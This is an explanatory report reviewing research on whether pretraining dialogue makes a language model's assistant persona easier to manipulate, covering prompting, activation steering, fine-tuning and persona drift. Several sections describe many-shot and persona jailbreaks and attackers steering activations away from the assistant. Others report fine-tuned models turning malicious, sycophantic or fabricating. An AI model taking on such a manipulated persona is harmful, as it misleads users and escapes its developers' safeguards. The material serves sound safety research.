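# Does more dialogue in pretraining data make a language model's persona easier to manipulate?

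## Dialogue, personas and the ways to change them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from a huge amount of text, including web pages, books, code, forum arguments and film subtitles. The people who wrote it disagree with each other and write in very different styles. Developers later train the model to answer as one character, a helpful assistant with a fairly steady manner and set of values.

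A user can change a chatbot's persona by telling it to play a pirate. An engineer can alter the model's internal signals while it writes, and anyone who has a copy of the model can train it further on politer or nastier text. Some models' personas are easier to change than others, and one possible reason is the amount of dialogue in their pretraining data. No published experiment appears to have varied the share of dialogue and then measured how far people could change the resulting persona. The evidence on whether more dialogue makes a persona easier to manipulate is therefore partial. It comes from theory, training runs that changed the data for other reasons, measurements inside models, and comparisons between models with different histories.

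### From base model to assistant

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the task as predicting what comes next, given the start of a document. The model predicts one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The result is called a base model. When given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, because some web pages are lists of questions.

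Developers can get a rough assistant from a base model without further training. They format the input as a conversation between a user and an assistant and let the model write the assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues cite an early version that put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Post-training makes this behaviour reliable. Developers train the model on example conversations, preferences between answers, or rewards, and the resulting chat model still writes one side of a transcript.

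Many developers now treat the last part of pretraining as a separate stage called midtraining. The term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024 (*OctoThinker*, 2025), and Liu, Neubig and Xiong found no standard definition for it in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025). Their working definition is a phase that mixes specialised data (code, mathematics, text formatted as instructions) into the general pretraining data and is shorter than pretraining but longer than post-training. Developers usually also lower the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model. It falls quickly to almost zero during midtraining (*ReMiT*, 2026).

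Midtraining adds a good deal of question-and-answer and instruction text, which a count of dialogue in the web crawl alone will miss. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens. Synthetic question-and-answer sets made up 13.9% of the mix, and instruction data made up another 6.1%.

Marks and colleagues use "persona" to mean a character that a language model simulates. A base model has to represent the people in a story to continue it. In their example, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and a sensible next sentence depends on what each of them knows and wants. They argue that post-training selects and refines one of these personas. The field has not agreed on a more precise definition. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*,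 Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers use "persona" interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character".

In this report, "persona" means the traits, values and style that stay consistent across what one speaker says, or across what a model says while acting as one speaker. The assistant persona is the one a chat model shows by default. Speaker inference, a step in the theory, means working out from the context what kind of speaker is producing the text. Persona binding, another step, means linking the assistant persona to a persona the model already learned in pretraining.

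### What counts as dialogue

The dialogue share of a pretraining dataset is the fraction of its tokens that come from text in which two or more speakers take turns. This fraction is hard to determine because "dialogue" covers several very different sorts of text.

Forum threads and comment sections are the largest source of dialogue on the open web. *Testimole-Conversational* (2026) describes a 30-billion-word collection of Italian discussion boards from 1996 to 2024, offered partly as pretraining data. Several people may answer the same post, so *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) recommends storing threads as trees that link each message to the one it replies to. Question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange have a more regular structure, with an asker and some answerers. A page of frequently asked questions has the same layout, but one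 organisation writes both the questions and the answers.

Transcripts record actual speech. *CLASS-IT* (2025), a project on very small models, used transcripts of telephone conversations from Switchboard and of talk with young children from CHILDES. It also used film and television subtitles from OpenSubtitles. Subtitles and scripts are invented speech, and subtitles often don't identify the speaker. Novels mix conversation with narration, in which a narrator tells the reader who spoke and sometimes why.

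Two newer sources of dialogue already contain an AI assistant or something close to it. The first is logs of people talking to chatbots, such as LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public set from which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) drew test data. The second is synthetic conversation, which developers generate from ordinary documents. *DocTalk* (2025) used a mix of 25% conversational data, 5% books and 70% web text, with the conversations written as exchanges between a user and an assistant.

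These differences could easily matter for personas. A long comment thread may have thirty people who each write once, while a novel may follow the same two speakers for three hundred pages. In a synthetic conversation, one courteous helper gives every answer. Doubling the share of dialogue with comment threads is therefore a different experiment from doubling it with synthetic chats, even if the reported percentages are the same.

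### How much dialogue the web holds

The most direct estimates of how much conversation pretraining data contains come from Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, a study by the data company DatologyAI that introduced a method called BeyondWeb. Before training small models on mixes with more conversation, they measured how much there was in RedPajama, an open pretraining corpus. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label 10,000 random documents as conversational if they contained back-and-forth exchanges, or questions followed by relevant answers, and under 2.7% qualified. Their appendix describes what looks like the same exercise with GPT-4 and a different corpus, C4, so it is slightly unclear which model and corpus produced the figure. They also counted everything in four format categories (audio transcripts, customer support, FAQs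 and question-and-answer forums), which came to 3.67%.

Maini and colleagues treat the figures as roughly in line with each other, but the agreement seems less reassuring given what the categories contain. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the categories and sorts web pages into 24 formats (DatologyAI's account gives the number as 20). "Customer Support" means material that an organisation writes for the general public, and the example is a troubleshooting guide, which has no turn-taking. "Audio Transcript" includes interviews and court hearings, but also lectures and speeches. "Comment Section", which covers Reddit and other discussion forums, is not among the four categories.

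It is also much larger than any of them. The table gives percentages from Wettig and colleagues for their cleaned web corpus, and for the same corpus after each of two popular quality filters. The sums are calculated from their figures.

| Format | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM-fasttext filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio transcript | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Q&A forum | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
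| Customer support | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| FAQ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Sum of these four | 4.5 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| Comment section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Sum with comment sections | 12.8 | 8.4 | 21.3 |

Counting comment sections as dialogue raises its share of the cleaned corpus from 4.5% to 12.8%. The choice of filter matters about as much. FineWeb-Edu favours educational pages and keeps fewer forum pages. DCLM-fasttext favours text similar to a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations, and it raises the share including comments above 20%. A developer who picks DCLM-fasttext to improve test scores therefore also changes the dialogue share, probably unintentionally.

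These numbers only approximate the fraction of tokens in which speakers take turns. The 2.7% is a share of documents, regardless of their length. Each page gets a single format label, so a personal blog that contains a long conversation is labelled only as a blog. "Creative Writing", at 1.9% of the corpus, includes both novels full of dialogue and poems with none. The labels also come from a small classifier that Wettig and colleagues trained to imitate a large model, and it matched the large model 91.8% of the time when the large model was confident. The evidence therefore supports only a rough estimate of a few per cent, or about an eighth if Reddit counts as dialogue.

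### Three ways to change a persona

The easiest way to change a persona is through context, the text a model is given when it answers. A user can ask for a different manner, and the business that runs the chatbot can write a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. A long conversation can also change the persona without any instruction.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers that each layer inside the model computes as it processes text. Researchers add a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations while the model generates its answer. They call a direction a persona vector if it raises or lowers a particular trait, and they find it by contrasting text that shows the trait with text that does not.

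Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model itself, so the new persona stays until someone trains it away. The effects can be hard to foresee. When Anthropic fine-tuned models on wrong answers to mathematics questions, the resulting models expressed malice, flattered users and made things up.

Anyone can prompt a model. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* that fine-tuning and activation steering generally work better than prompting, but that ordinary users often cannot use either because they lack the computing power or access to the model's internals.

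### How researchers score the change

Steerability is how far a given intervention moves a model's measured traits, whoever makes the intervention. For prompting, Miehling and colleagues built a benchmark around yes-or-no questions. They list a few principles in the system prompt, such as the importance of keeping very organised, and then ask the model whether it would say some other statement about tidiness or carelessness. The answers give a distribution for the trait before steering and another one after. The steerability index for pushing a trait upward is

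index = [W(base, top) − W(steered, top)] ÷ W(top, bottom)

where "top" is the distribution for a model that always answers in the trait's direction, "bottom" is the one for a model that never does, and W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that each distribution is a single point. A model that gives the conscientious answer 80% of the time before steering and 95% after scores (0.20 − 0.05) ÷ 1, or 0.15. It could never have scored above 0.20, because it started near the ceiling. So a low index can mean that a model resists the prompt, or just that it had little room to move. Miehling and colleagues found both effects in the models of 2024.

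Another prompting score is the fraction of replies in which a model claims to be somebody other than the assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) gave three open models system prompts for 50 roles, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked them questions like "Who are you?" A separate language model, the judge, decided whether the model answered as the assistant or as somebody else.

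Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured the effect of activation steering in the usual way. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed a trait, and they subtracted the average without steering from the average with it. In one test of the trait they call "evil", with prompts written as dialogue, adding a persona vector raised the average from 1.3 to 20.1, a change of 18.8 points. The standard deviation across answers was 29.3 points, so probably many answers hardly changed while some became very malicious.

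For fine-tuning, the same subtraction uses one rating from before the extra training and one from after. A control helps because almost any training shifts a model somewhat. Anthropic trained some models on chat samples that its persona vectors had flagged and others on random samples from the same logs. The samples that most strongly activated the vector for sycophancy, or insincere flattery, produced the most sycophantic models.

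These scores depend on the strength of the intervention. For prompts, strength is the number of principles in the list, and for fine-tuning it is the number of examples and training steps. For activation steering it is the size of the added vector, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled to the typical size of each model's own activations so that the same setting has the same relative strength in every model. A claim that one model is easier to manipulate than another means very little unless the interventions are matched in strength and each model has a baseline. The judges also make mistakes. Lu and colleagues compared their judge of harmful answers with a human on 200 samples and found 91.6% agreement, which is decent, but the remaining disagreement could hide a small difference between two models.

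### Steerability, attack and drift

Miehling and colleagues treat steerability as desirable because they want models that can represent many cultures and value systems, which a model with a fixed persona can't do. Current training tends to aim at one average preference instead. Users also want different personas. For example, a law firm may want a terse assistant, and a novelist may want a convincing villain. Because a steerability score measures how far the persona moved but not who moved it or why, a high score does not by itself indicate a security flaw.

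Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' activations that can be used to make a model's persona either harder or easier to change. They calculated this direction, which they called the Assistant Axis, as the difference between a model's activations when it answers as its normal self and when it plays other characters. When they pushed models away from the assistant end, the models took on other identities more readily, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) worked slightly more often. Pushing the other way made jailbreaks fail more often. The jailbreaks told the model to adopt a persona likely to comply. Before any steering, they drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same sort of question with no persona attached. When Lu and colleagues limited how far activations could move from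 the assistant end, harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on their tests of ability. A developer can use the axis this way to protect a model, but an attacker with a copy of the model can push its activations in the opposite direction.

How easily a model's traits change is also separate from how stable its identity is. When told to act as a lawyer, the unmodified models in this study typically offered legal advice but still identified themselves as language models, so their manner changed without a change in identity. After steering, one of them, Qwen 3 32B, claimed in the role of an economist that it had been born in São Paulo.

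A model's persona can also change over a long conversation without anyone trying to change it, which is called persona drift. Lu and colleagues measured this in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other AI models playing ordinary users and no system prompt or attack. The three models they tested stayed near the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona.

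Drift does depend on what users write, even though these users had not asked for a new character. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Still, steerability and drift can vary separately. One model might turn sarcastic on request and go straight back when told to stop. Another might ignore the request for sarcasm but start to talk like a mystic forty minutes into a conversation about loneliness. More dialogue in pretraining could affect one tendency without the other, and steering scores alone would not measure a change in drift.

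## Why dialogue could make a persona easier or harder to change

Years before ChatGPT, researchers who trained chatbots on other people's conversations found that the chatbots contradicted themselves about who they were. A team at Microsoft trained one on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. It answered that it lived in Los Angeles, but then gave Madrid as the city and England as the country. It also answered that it was born in Canada and grew up in Texas, gave its age as both 16 and 18, and gave both psychology and English literature as the subject it had studied.

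*A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) attributes inconsistent answers from conversational models to how they choose a reply. They pick the likeliest one, which reflects a consensus of everyone in the training data, so their answers to different questions may contradict each other. For example, most Twitter users are not pregnant, so "I'm not pregnant" is a safe reply whoever is speaking. "I'm pregnant" only makes sense from someone who would also say she is a woman, but picking the consensus reply to each question does not keep those two answers consistent.

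To fix this, they gave each of 74,003 Twitter users a vector, a list of numbers that the network learned from that user's replies. The network took this vector as an extra input for every word it generated. Users who wrote alike got similar vectors, so a simulated user who sounded British could say he lived in the UK even if nobody in the data had asked him where he lived. The improvement was small. Human judges compared pairs of answers from the new system and the old one. Excluding ties, they rated the new system clearly more consistent in 6.1% of cases and the old one in 1.6%. Most of the other judgments favored one system only "somewhat". One simulated user still said they lived in Jakarta but came from England, and that they had studied both business and psychology.

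Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, made the same diagnosis, that training on film subtitles, Reddit or Twitter produces a model averaged over many speakers. They put the identity into words instead of numbers. Crowdworkers wrote 1,155 profiles of at least five short sentences each ("I am a vegetarian. I like swimming."), and other crowdworkers chatted in pairs while each played one of the profiles. Networks that read a speaker's profile along with the conversation predicted that speaker's next line better. (The complaint has since reversed: *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (2026) measures how much Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 overuse the personas they receive, partly on the same dataset.)

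Training on conversations between thousands of strangers produced chatbots with no stable identity, which seems like a reason to expect more dialogue to make a persona easier to change. Both remedies worked by letting someone outside the model choose its persona. A chatbot that reliably follows a profile is more consistent within a conversation, but it is also easier to give a different persona.

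### A mixture of possible speakers

A modern model has the same averaging problem in a subtler form. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the probability of the next utterance as

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next utterance, c is the conversation so far, and z is the speaker's hidden state, which covers personality, emotions, beliefs and goals and is never labeled in the training text. p(z | c) is the probability of a particular kind of speaker given the conversation, and estimating it is called speaker inference. p(u | c, z) is the probability that this kind of speaker would say u. The integral averages this second probability over all possible speakers, weighting each by how likely it is given the conversation.

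The formula can also be used to generate a reply, by picking a plausible speaker and then sampling what that speaker would say. If the conversation so far is only "Where do you live?", almost anybody could be answering, and two runs can easily produce Los Angeles and Madrid. Kang and colleagues do not count this as an error, because many different people fit the same brief description, but contradictions within one conversation are different. Once the model has answered Los Angeles, that answer is part of the context c and should rule out nearly everyone who lives in Madrid. The Microsoft network was trained on windows of only three turns, so it saw few examples of earlier answers constraining later ones.

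More context narrows the range of speakers a model might simulate. Kang and colleagues recommend a long life story to keep a base model simulating roughly the same person, but much shorter context can also have an effect. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a test on questions where the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. Attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%, though neither prompt contained any facts about the questions. The model already had knowledge that its first answers didn't reflect, and the prompt changed whose answers it was predicting.

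A different pretraining mix could affect this process in at least two ways. It could change the probability a model assigns to each possible speaker before the first line, or how much each new line changes those probabilities.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues extend this idea to chat models. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a distribution over personas, and each post-training example then acts as evidence about which of them is the assistant. Personas that would have given the trained answer become more likely, and the others become less likely. The result is still a distribution, so a conversation can shift it again. Their example is the many-shot jailbreak, in which an attacker fills the prompt with faked exchanges where the assistant agrees to everything. They argue that this gives the model overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with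 all requests.

They explain fine-tuning in the same terms. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes start saying they want to harm people, apparently because someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious. Training on the same code doesn't have this effect if the user's prompt in the training examples asks for insecure code, since writing it on request isn't a sign of malice. On this account, prompting and fine-tuning both change how likely the model is to adopt personas that mostly existed already.

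Marks and colleagues say that a model can learn to simulate characters from any text if predicting it requires modeling a person. They mention stories, speeches by Barack Obama, and web forums, where the model has to simulate the participants' goals, personalities and writing styles. They do not rank these sources or estimate how much of each a model needs, so no prediction about dialogue share follows from the persona selection model alone. A corpus with few forum threads but plenty of novels might teach a model to simulate characters just as well as one with more threads.

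Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory covers. They think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only reweights what a base model already predicts. If post-training also creates new mechanisms, the pretraining mix will matter less than the theory suggests.

### How quickly evidence could displace the assistant

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the two effects of pretraining data need separate treatment. Suppose a model initially assigns a 95% probability to simulating the assistant and 5% to simulating one other speaker. Suppose also that each turn of the conversation is three times as likely if the speaker is the other one. By Bayes' rule, each turn then triples the odds on the other speaker. The odds start at 1 to 19 and go to 3 to 19, 9 to 19 and then 27 to 19, so after three turns the other speaker is more likely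 than the assistant.

The table gives the other speaker's probability after each turn, for this case and two variations.

| Turns | 95% prior, evidence 3 to 1 | 99% prior, evidence 3 to 1 | 95% prior, evidence 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 14% | 3% | 21% |
| 2 | 32% | 8% | **57%** |
| 3 | **59%** | 21% | 87% |
| 4 | 81% | 45% | 97% |
| 5 | 93% | **71%** | 99% |

A prior of 99% delays the switch from the third turn to the fifth, while evidence of 5 to 1 brings it forward to the second. Post-training presumably sets much of the prior. Dialogue in pretraining could plausibly raise the evidence ratio by making a model quicker to recognise a speaker. It could also raise the prior if much of the dialogue featured an assistant with a consistent persona. These two effects could offset each other, so doubling the share of dialogue might produce no visible change.

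Real models do behave roughly like this, as Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues found in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). They filled a prompt with up to 128 yes-or-no exchanges in which the assistant had answered like, say, a psychopath or a narcissist. Then they measured how likely Llama 3.1 8B was to answer the next question the same way. They also added steering vectors of various strengths. One equation fitted the results:

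log odds of the new persona = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

In the equation, b is the starting odds, N is the number of exchanges in the prompt, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α discounts that evidence as more accumulates. For steering, m is its strength and a is how much difference it makes. The equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on combinations that were not used to fit it.

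Every turn counts in full in the two-speaker example, but in real models later turns add less. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of turns (an assumption made for convenience, not a measured result), the switches in the table would come after 8, 18 and 4 turns instead of 3, 5 and 2. A strong prior would then protect the assistant for much longer than in the two-speaker example. The change would still be abrupt, because probability moves slowly at first and quickly near the halfway point, so a persona that has barely changed after fifty examples may still be replaced by the seventieth.

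In the equation, steering adds a constant to the starting odds. An attacker who can edit activations therefore needs fewer examples in the prompt, but needs more if a defender steers the other way. This pattern did not hold under very strong steering, and in one small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect on behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that some models may not represent a given trait distinctly enough to steer.

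They did not compare models with different pretraining data, but their equation suggests how such models would differ. As the share of dialogue rises, γ should rise if dialogue makes models better at recognising speakers, and b should fall if it entrenches the assistant persona. A test that recorded only whether a persona had changed by the tenth message could not distinguish these two effects.

### Dialogue as practice in recognising speakers

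More dialogue could make a persona easier to change because the speaker changes often in dialogue. In a forum thread, a new person may appear every few lines, and a model can predict the rest of a comment much better if it infers from the first sentence that the writer is a sarcastic teenager. An encyclopaedia article gives far less practice at this, since the same voice usually continues to the end. On this argument, models trained on more dialogue should need fewer cues to adopt a different persona.

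If this is right, threads with many strangers should have the largest effect, and the effect should appear in base models as well as chat models. Extra dialogue should help prompting more than activation steering, because steering does not depend on the model inferring who is speaking. It could still make steering easier if it led the model to represent personality traits more separately from other features.

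Post-training may erase the effect, though. Kang and colleagues argue that once a model has become an assistant, its personality is largely independent of the context, and only things like goals still vary. That seems too strong as a general rule. The models in the Bigelow experiments were all chat models, and enough examples changed their answers. Lu and colleagues also found that their persona jailbreaks succeeded most of the time. Still, Kang and colleagues could be right about ordinary conversations, where the user writes a few messages and isn't trying to jailbreak the model.

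A model that recognises speakers well should also keep them separate, which could make the assistant harder to change. If a user writes like a pirate, that is evidence about the user. If the user asks the assistant to talk like a pirate, a helpful assistant would use the voice and remain an assistant. More dialogue might therefore weaken the influence of what users write while strengthening the influence of faked assistant replies, as in a many-shot jailbreak. Current chat models don't separate the speakers completely. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish a user's message reporting the result of a coin flip. Heads meant the assistant would get a task it liked, and tails meant one it disliked. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave each outcome a probability near 50%.

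### Dialogue as practice in staying the same person

Long conversations between the same people could also teach a model to hold on to an identity. If a woman mentions her sister early in an interview, for example, a model can better predict her answers an hour later by carrying that detail forward. Enough text of this kind might make the assistant persona harder to dislodge and less prone to drift.

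Under this hypothesis, the number of turns each speaker takes matters more than the share of dialogue in the pretraining data. Interviews, plays and long chats with one assistant should help, while comment threads and subtitles with no speaker names should have little effect.

The early chatbot work supports this less strongly than it appears to. Li and colleagues supplied the identity as a vector, and Zhang and colleagues as a profile. Their systems learned to match whatever identity they received, and neither experiment tested whether a chatbot would keep its identity when somebody tried to change it. The same training might well produce a model that readily accepts a new profile halfway through a conversation.

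A tendency to maintain an identity would apply to whichever persona was active, so a model that took forty messages to shift from assistant to mystic might take just as long to shift back. A steerability test that stops when the persona changes would miss this. To measure it, researchers would also need to ask the model to return to the assistant persona and count the turns it takes.

### Whether stories do the same job

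Transcripts record what people say, while a narrator can also explain why they say it. In the story about Linda and David, the narrator reveals why David's reference is lukewarm. A transcript of his phone call might contain only the reference. Andreas suggests that even a small number of documents with explicit information about their authors' beliefs and goals might help a model learn to infer them. Fiction contains a lot of similar information about its characters.

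If narrative matters as much as dialogue, a developer could replace forum threads with novels and end up with a persona about as steerable as before. The developer would have to remove both to make a difference. Knowing that a corpus contains little dialogue would then be of little use for predicting steerability without also knowing how much fiction it contains.

An Olmo 3 base model seems to represent the trait "evil" similarly whether a character is talking or a narrator is describing him. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted a persona vector for the trait from each of three kinds of text (character descriptions, dialogue and narration), then tried each vector on all three. The narration vector raised the evil score in dialogue by 25.5 points, compared with 18.8 for the dialogue vector.

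However, this experiment compares three ways of prompting a model already trained on all the texts, so it cannot show which texts produced the trait. It also covers only one trait. Individual answers varied so widely that the gap between the two vectors could be due to chance. In the other direction, the dialogue vector transferred poorly, raising the score in narration by only 3.7 points, which may also be due to chance.

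Unlike forum threads, stories also have characters who change. Marks and colleagues worry that a model might simulate a whole plot around its assistant, as in *Breaking Bad*, where a decent man gradually becomes a criminal. The assistant would be sincerely helpful at the start, and nothing in its character would yet give a warning. A fiction-heavy corpus might therefore increase drift even if it had the same effect as dialogue on how a model responds to a direct request.

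### Consistency without conversation

Alternatively, the format may hardly matter, and models may learn personas from any text in which a speaker stays consistent. Andreas built a toy encyclopaedia, containing no dialogue, to show how this could work. One type of author believed one set of propositions, a second type believed a different set, and a third believed both. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten propositions that a single author believed, but the articles weren't labelled by author type.

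Andreas trained a small network to predict the text of an encyclopaedia with three kinds of author. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of a new article. When Andreas set the network's state to the average for the first kind of author, an early form of activation steering, it produced that author's beliefs 89% of the time. So the network learned from text with no conversation in it both to recognise its authors and to imitate one on demand. Web text is much messier than this encyclopaedia, though, and real people change their minds.

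Larger models show a similar effect. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person comments in a consistent assistant voice to ordinary pretraining documents, and the finished chat models followed the intended values more closely.

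Under this hypothesis, rewriting articles as conversations should not affect how easily the persona can be changed, provided the content and speakers stay the same. Replacing many unrelated speakers with one consistent speaker should have a large effect, even if the share of dialogue stays fixed. If both predictions held, developers would have little reason to track the share of dialogue, except as a rough indicator of who is speaking in the data.

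The results of Minder and colleagues also give a reason to think format matters. They put a special marker before each comment, and the chat models later saw the same marker before the assistant's replies. The comments were not dialogue, but the marker linked them to it. The benefits also shrank when post-training used ordinary answers that did not match the voice from pretraining, so a model can evidently learn a persona that its assistant does not adopt. Pretraining dialogue that looks like a user talking to an assistant might connect the learned persona to the assistant. Format could therefore influence which persona the assistant adopts, even if it does little to teach personas.

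## Pretraining runs that vary the share of conversation

Nobody appears to have pretrained the same model with different shares of dialogue and then tried to change each version's persona. In May 2026, Moskvoretskii and colleagues still listed as future work the question of which pretraining data shape personas. Minder and colleagues altered the pretraining text and then examined the persona, but they did not vary the share of dialogue.

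None of the closest published runs isolates the effect of dialogue on how easily a persona can be manipulated. In some, researchers raised the amount of conversation but didn't test personas. In others, they tested how easily they could change a trait, but the text they had added was unusual in more than its format.

### From 4% conversation to 50%

*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* comes closest to a sweep of the dialogue share. Maini and colleagues estimated how much conversation RedPajama contains, then trained models with about 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. They trained one model on a random sample of the corpus, 3.67% of which was in their four conversational formats. For three others, they raised that share to 10%, 20% and 50% and filled the rest with random pages.

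The researchers scored the models on 14 standard benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense. They used only five-shot prompts, which put five solved examples before each question, because they were interested in back-and-forth exchanges.

| Conversational share | Average five-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3.67% | 43.2% |
| 10% | 43.5% |
| 20% | 44.0% |
| 50% | 44.1% |

Raising the share of conversation from 3.67% to 20% improved results by 0.8 percentage points, and raising it from 20% to 50% added only 0.1. Maini and colleagues conclude that matching the style of chat is useful but not sufficient. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it benefits commercially if simply adding more conversational pages is not enough.

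None of these tests measures a persona. They compare the probabilities a model gives to the listed options, so the model doesn't write an answer. The models also had no post-training, so they had no assistant persona to change.

The five solved examples offer a faint hint, because a many-shot jailbreak also puts examples in the prompt. A model that learns more from five solved questions might also learn more from five replies by a narcissist. This would appear as a larger γ, the weight of each piece of evidence, in the equation that Bigelow and colleagues fitted. But without scores for the same models with no examples, the gain could just as well come from the models having learned more answers in pretraining, since FAQ pages and question forums contain many.

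Another drawback for studying personas is that the total stayed at 20 billion tokens, so added conversation displaced other text. The 50% model saw only about half as much other web text as the baseline. The added conversation may also have been unrepresentative. If RedPajama resembles the corpus that Wettig and colleagues measured, more than half of the added conversation was audio transcripts.

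### The same pages rewritten as dialogue

Rewriting pages in a new format avoids some of these problems because the facts stay roughly the same. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had small language models rewrite educational web pages in various formats, and used the results to build an open dataset called FinePhrase. For each format, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks.

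The best ordinary web corpus, DCLM, scored 13.77. Pages rewritten as FAQs scored 14.45, and pages rewritten as sets of up to eight questions and answers scored 14.58. Tables (14.83) and mathematics problems (15.31) scored higher still.

Hugging Face's *The Synthetic Data Playbook*, a longer account of the paper's project, includes a format with two speakers, which the paper does not. This format, called "discussion", is one of nine new formats and turns each page into a conversation in which a teacher guides a student through the main points. It scored no better than DCLM, and neither did magazine articles, commentaries, explanations or narratives.

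Hugging Face also checked how much scores vary by chance. Across nine repeats of a short training run with different random seeds, scores ranged from 10.73 to 11.05. The FAQ format's lead of 0.68 over DCLM is about twice that spread, so it is probably real. DatologyAI's last step, from 44.0% to 44.1%, could easily be noise, although the two companies used different benchmarks and scoring.

Question-and-answer text may score well mainly because benchmarks consist of questions. Its gains came from science questions and reading comprehension, while all nine formats scored below DCLM on two common-sense tests. A format's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how the format affects a persona.

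Testing the trained models would be more informative. Rewriting an article as a discussion changes who is speaking as well as the layout, since a patient teacher and a student replace one anonymous author. The "explanation" format also aims to teach but has no second speaker. Comparing how readily models trained on these two formats take on a new persona would come fairly close to isolating the effect of turn-taking. Hugging Face reports no such test.

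The choice of rewriting model could also matter. Niklaus and colleagues looked at 1,000 mathematics rewrites from each of two models. Qwen 3 began 115 of its rewrites with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared only three times. Models trained on SmolLM2's data performed better, even though only 68% of its rewrites contained a complete solution. If dialogue behaves the same way, one rewriting model might produce ten million conversations with practically the same teacher, while another might produce a great variety of teachers, even with the same share of dialogue.

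### Why a rare trait might be hard to steer

The runs that come closest to measuring steerability are about toxicity. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suspected that developers make toxicity harder to control when they filter toxic text out of the pretraining data. (This is a different Li from the one who worked on the Twitter chatbots.)

Their reasoning starts from a shortage of space. A network represents features of text, such as its topic or tone, as directions in its activations. It usually has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its overlap with whichever other feature is closest to it:

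E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other feature j

Here vᵢ is the direction for feature i, scaled to a length of 1. E is 0 if the feature is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 if it shares a line with one of them. The absolute value counts opposite directions as entangled too, because pushing one down pushes the other up.

Entangled directions overlap, so steering a model's activations along one also moves them along the other. Suppose toxicity overlaps with informal spelling by 0.8. Removing ten units of toxicity would then also remove eight units of informal spelling. With an overlap of 0.2, it would remove only two, so an engineer could steer much harder before the text got worse.

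Li and colleagues built a tiny artificial language to test whether rare features are more entangled. Three generators each produced sequences from the same four symbols, but with different rules for which symbol came next. This gave twelve features (three generators times four sequences), which a small network had to represent in only four dimensions. Any twelve directions in four dimensions include at least one pair that overlaps by 0.43 or more. Li and colleagues then varied how much data one generator contributed and trained the network ten times on each mix.

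When that generator's data was scarce, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply and approached the average for the other features, at around 0.8. The toy experiment therefore supports the claim that a network separates rare features badly, but it gives no reason to expect that separation keeps improving once a feature is about as common as the rest. Space is also limited, so separating one feature more cleanly can make others more entangled.

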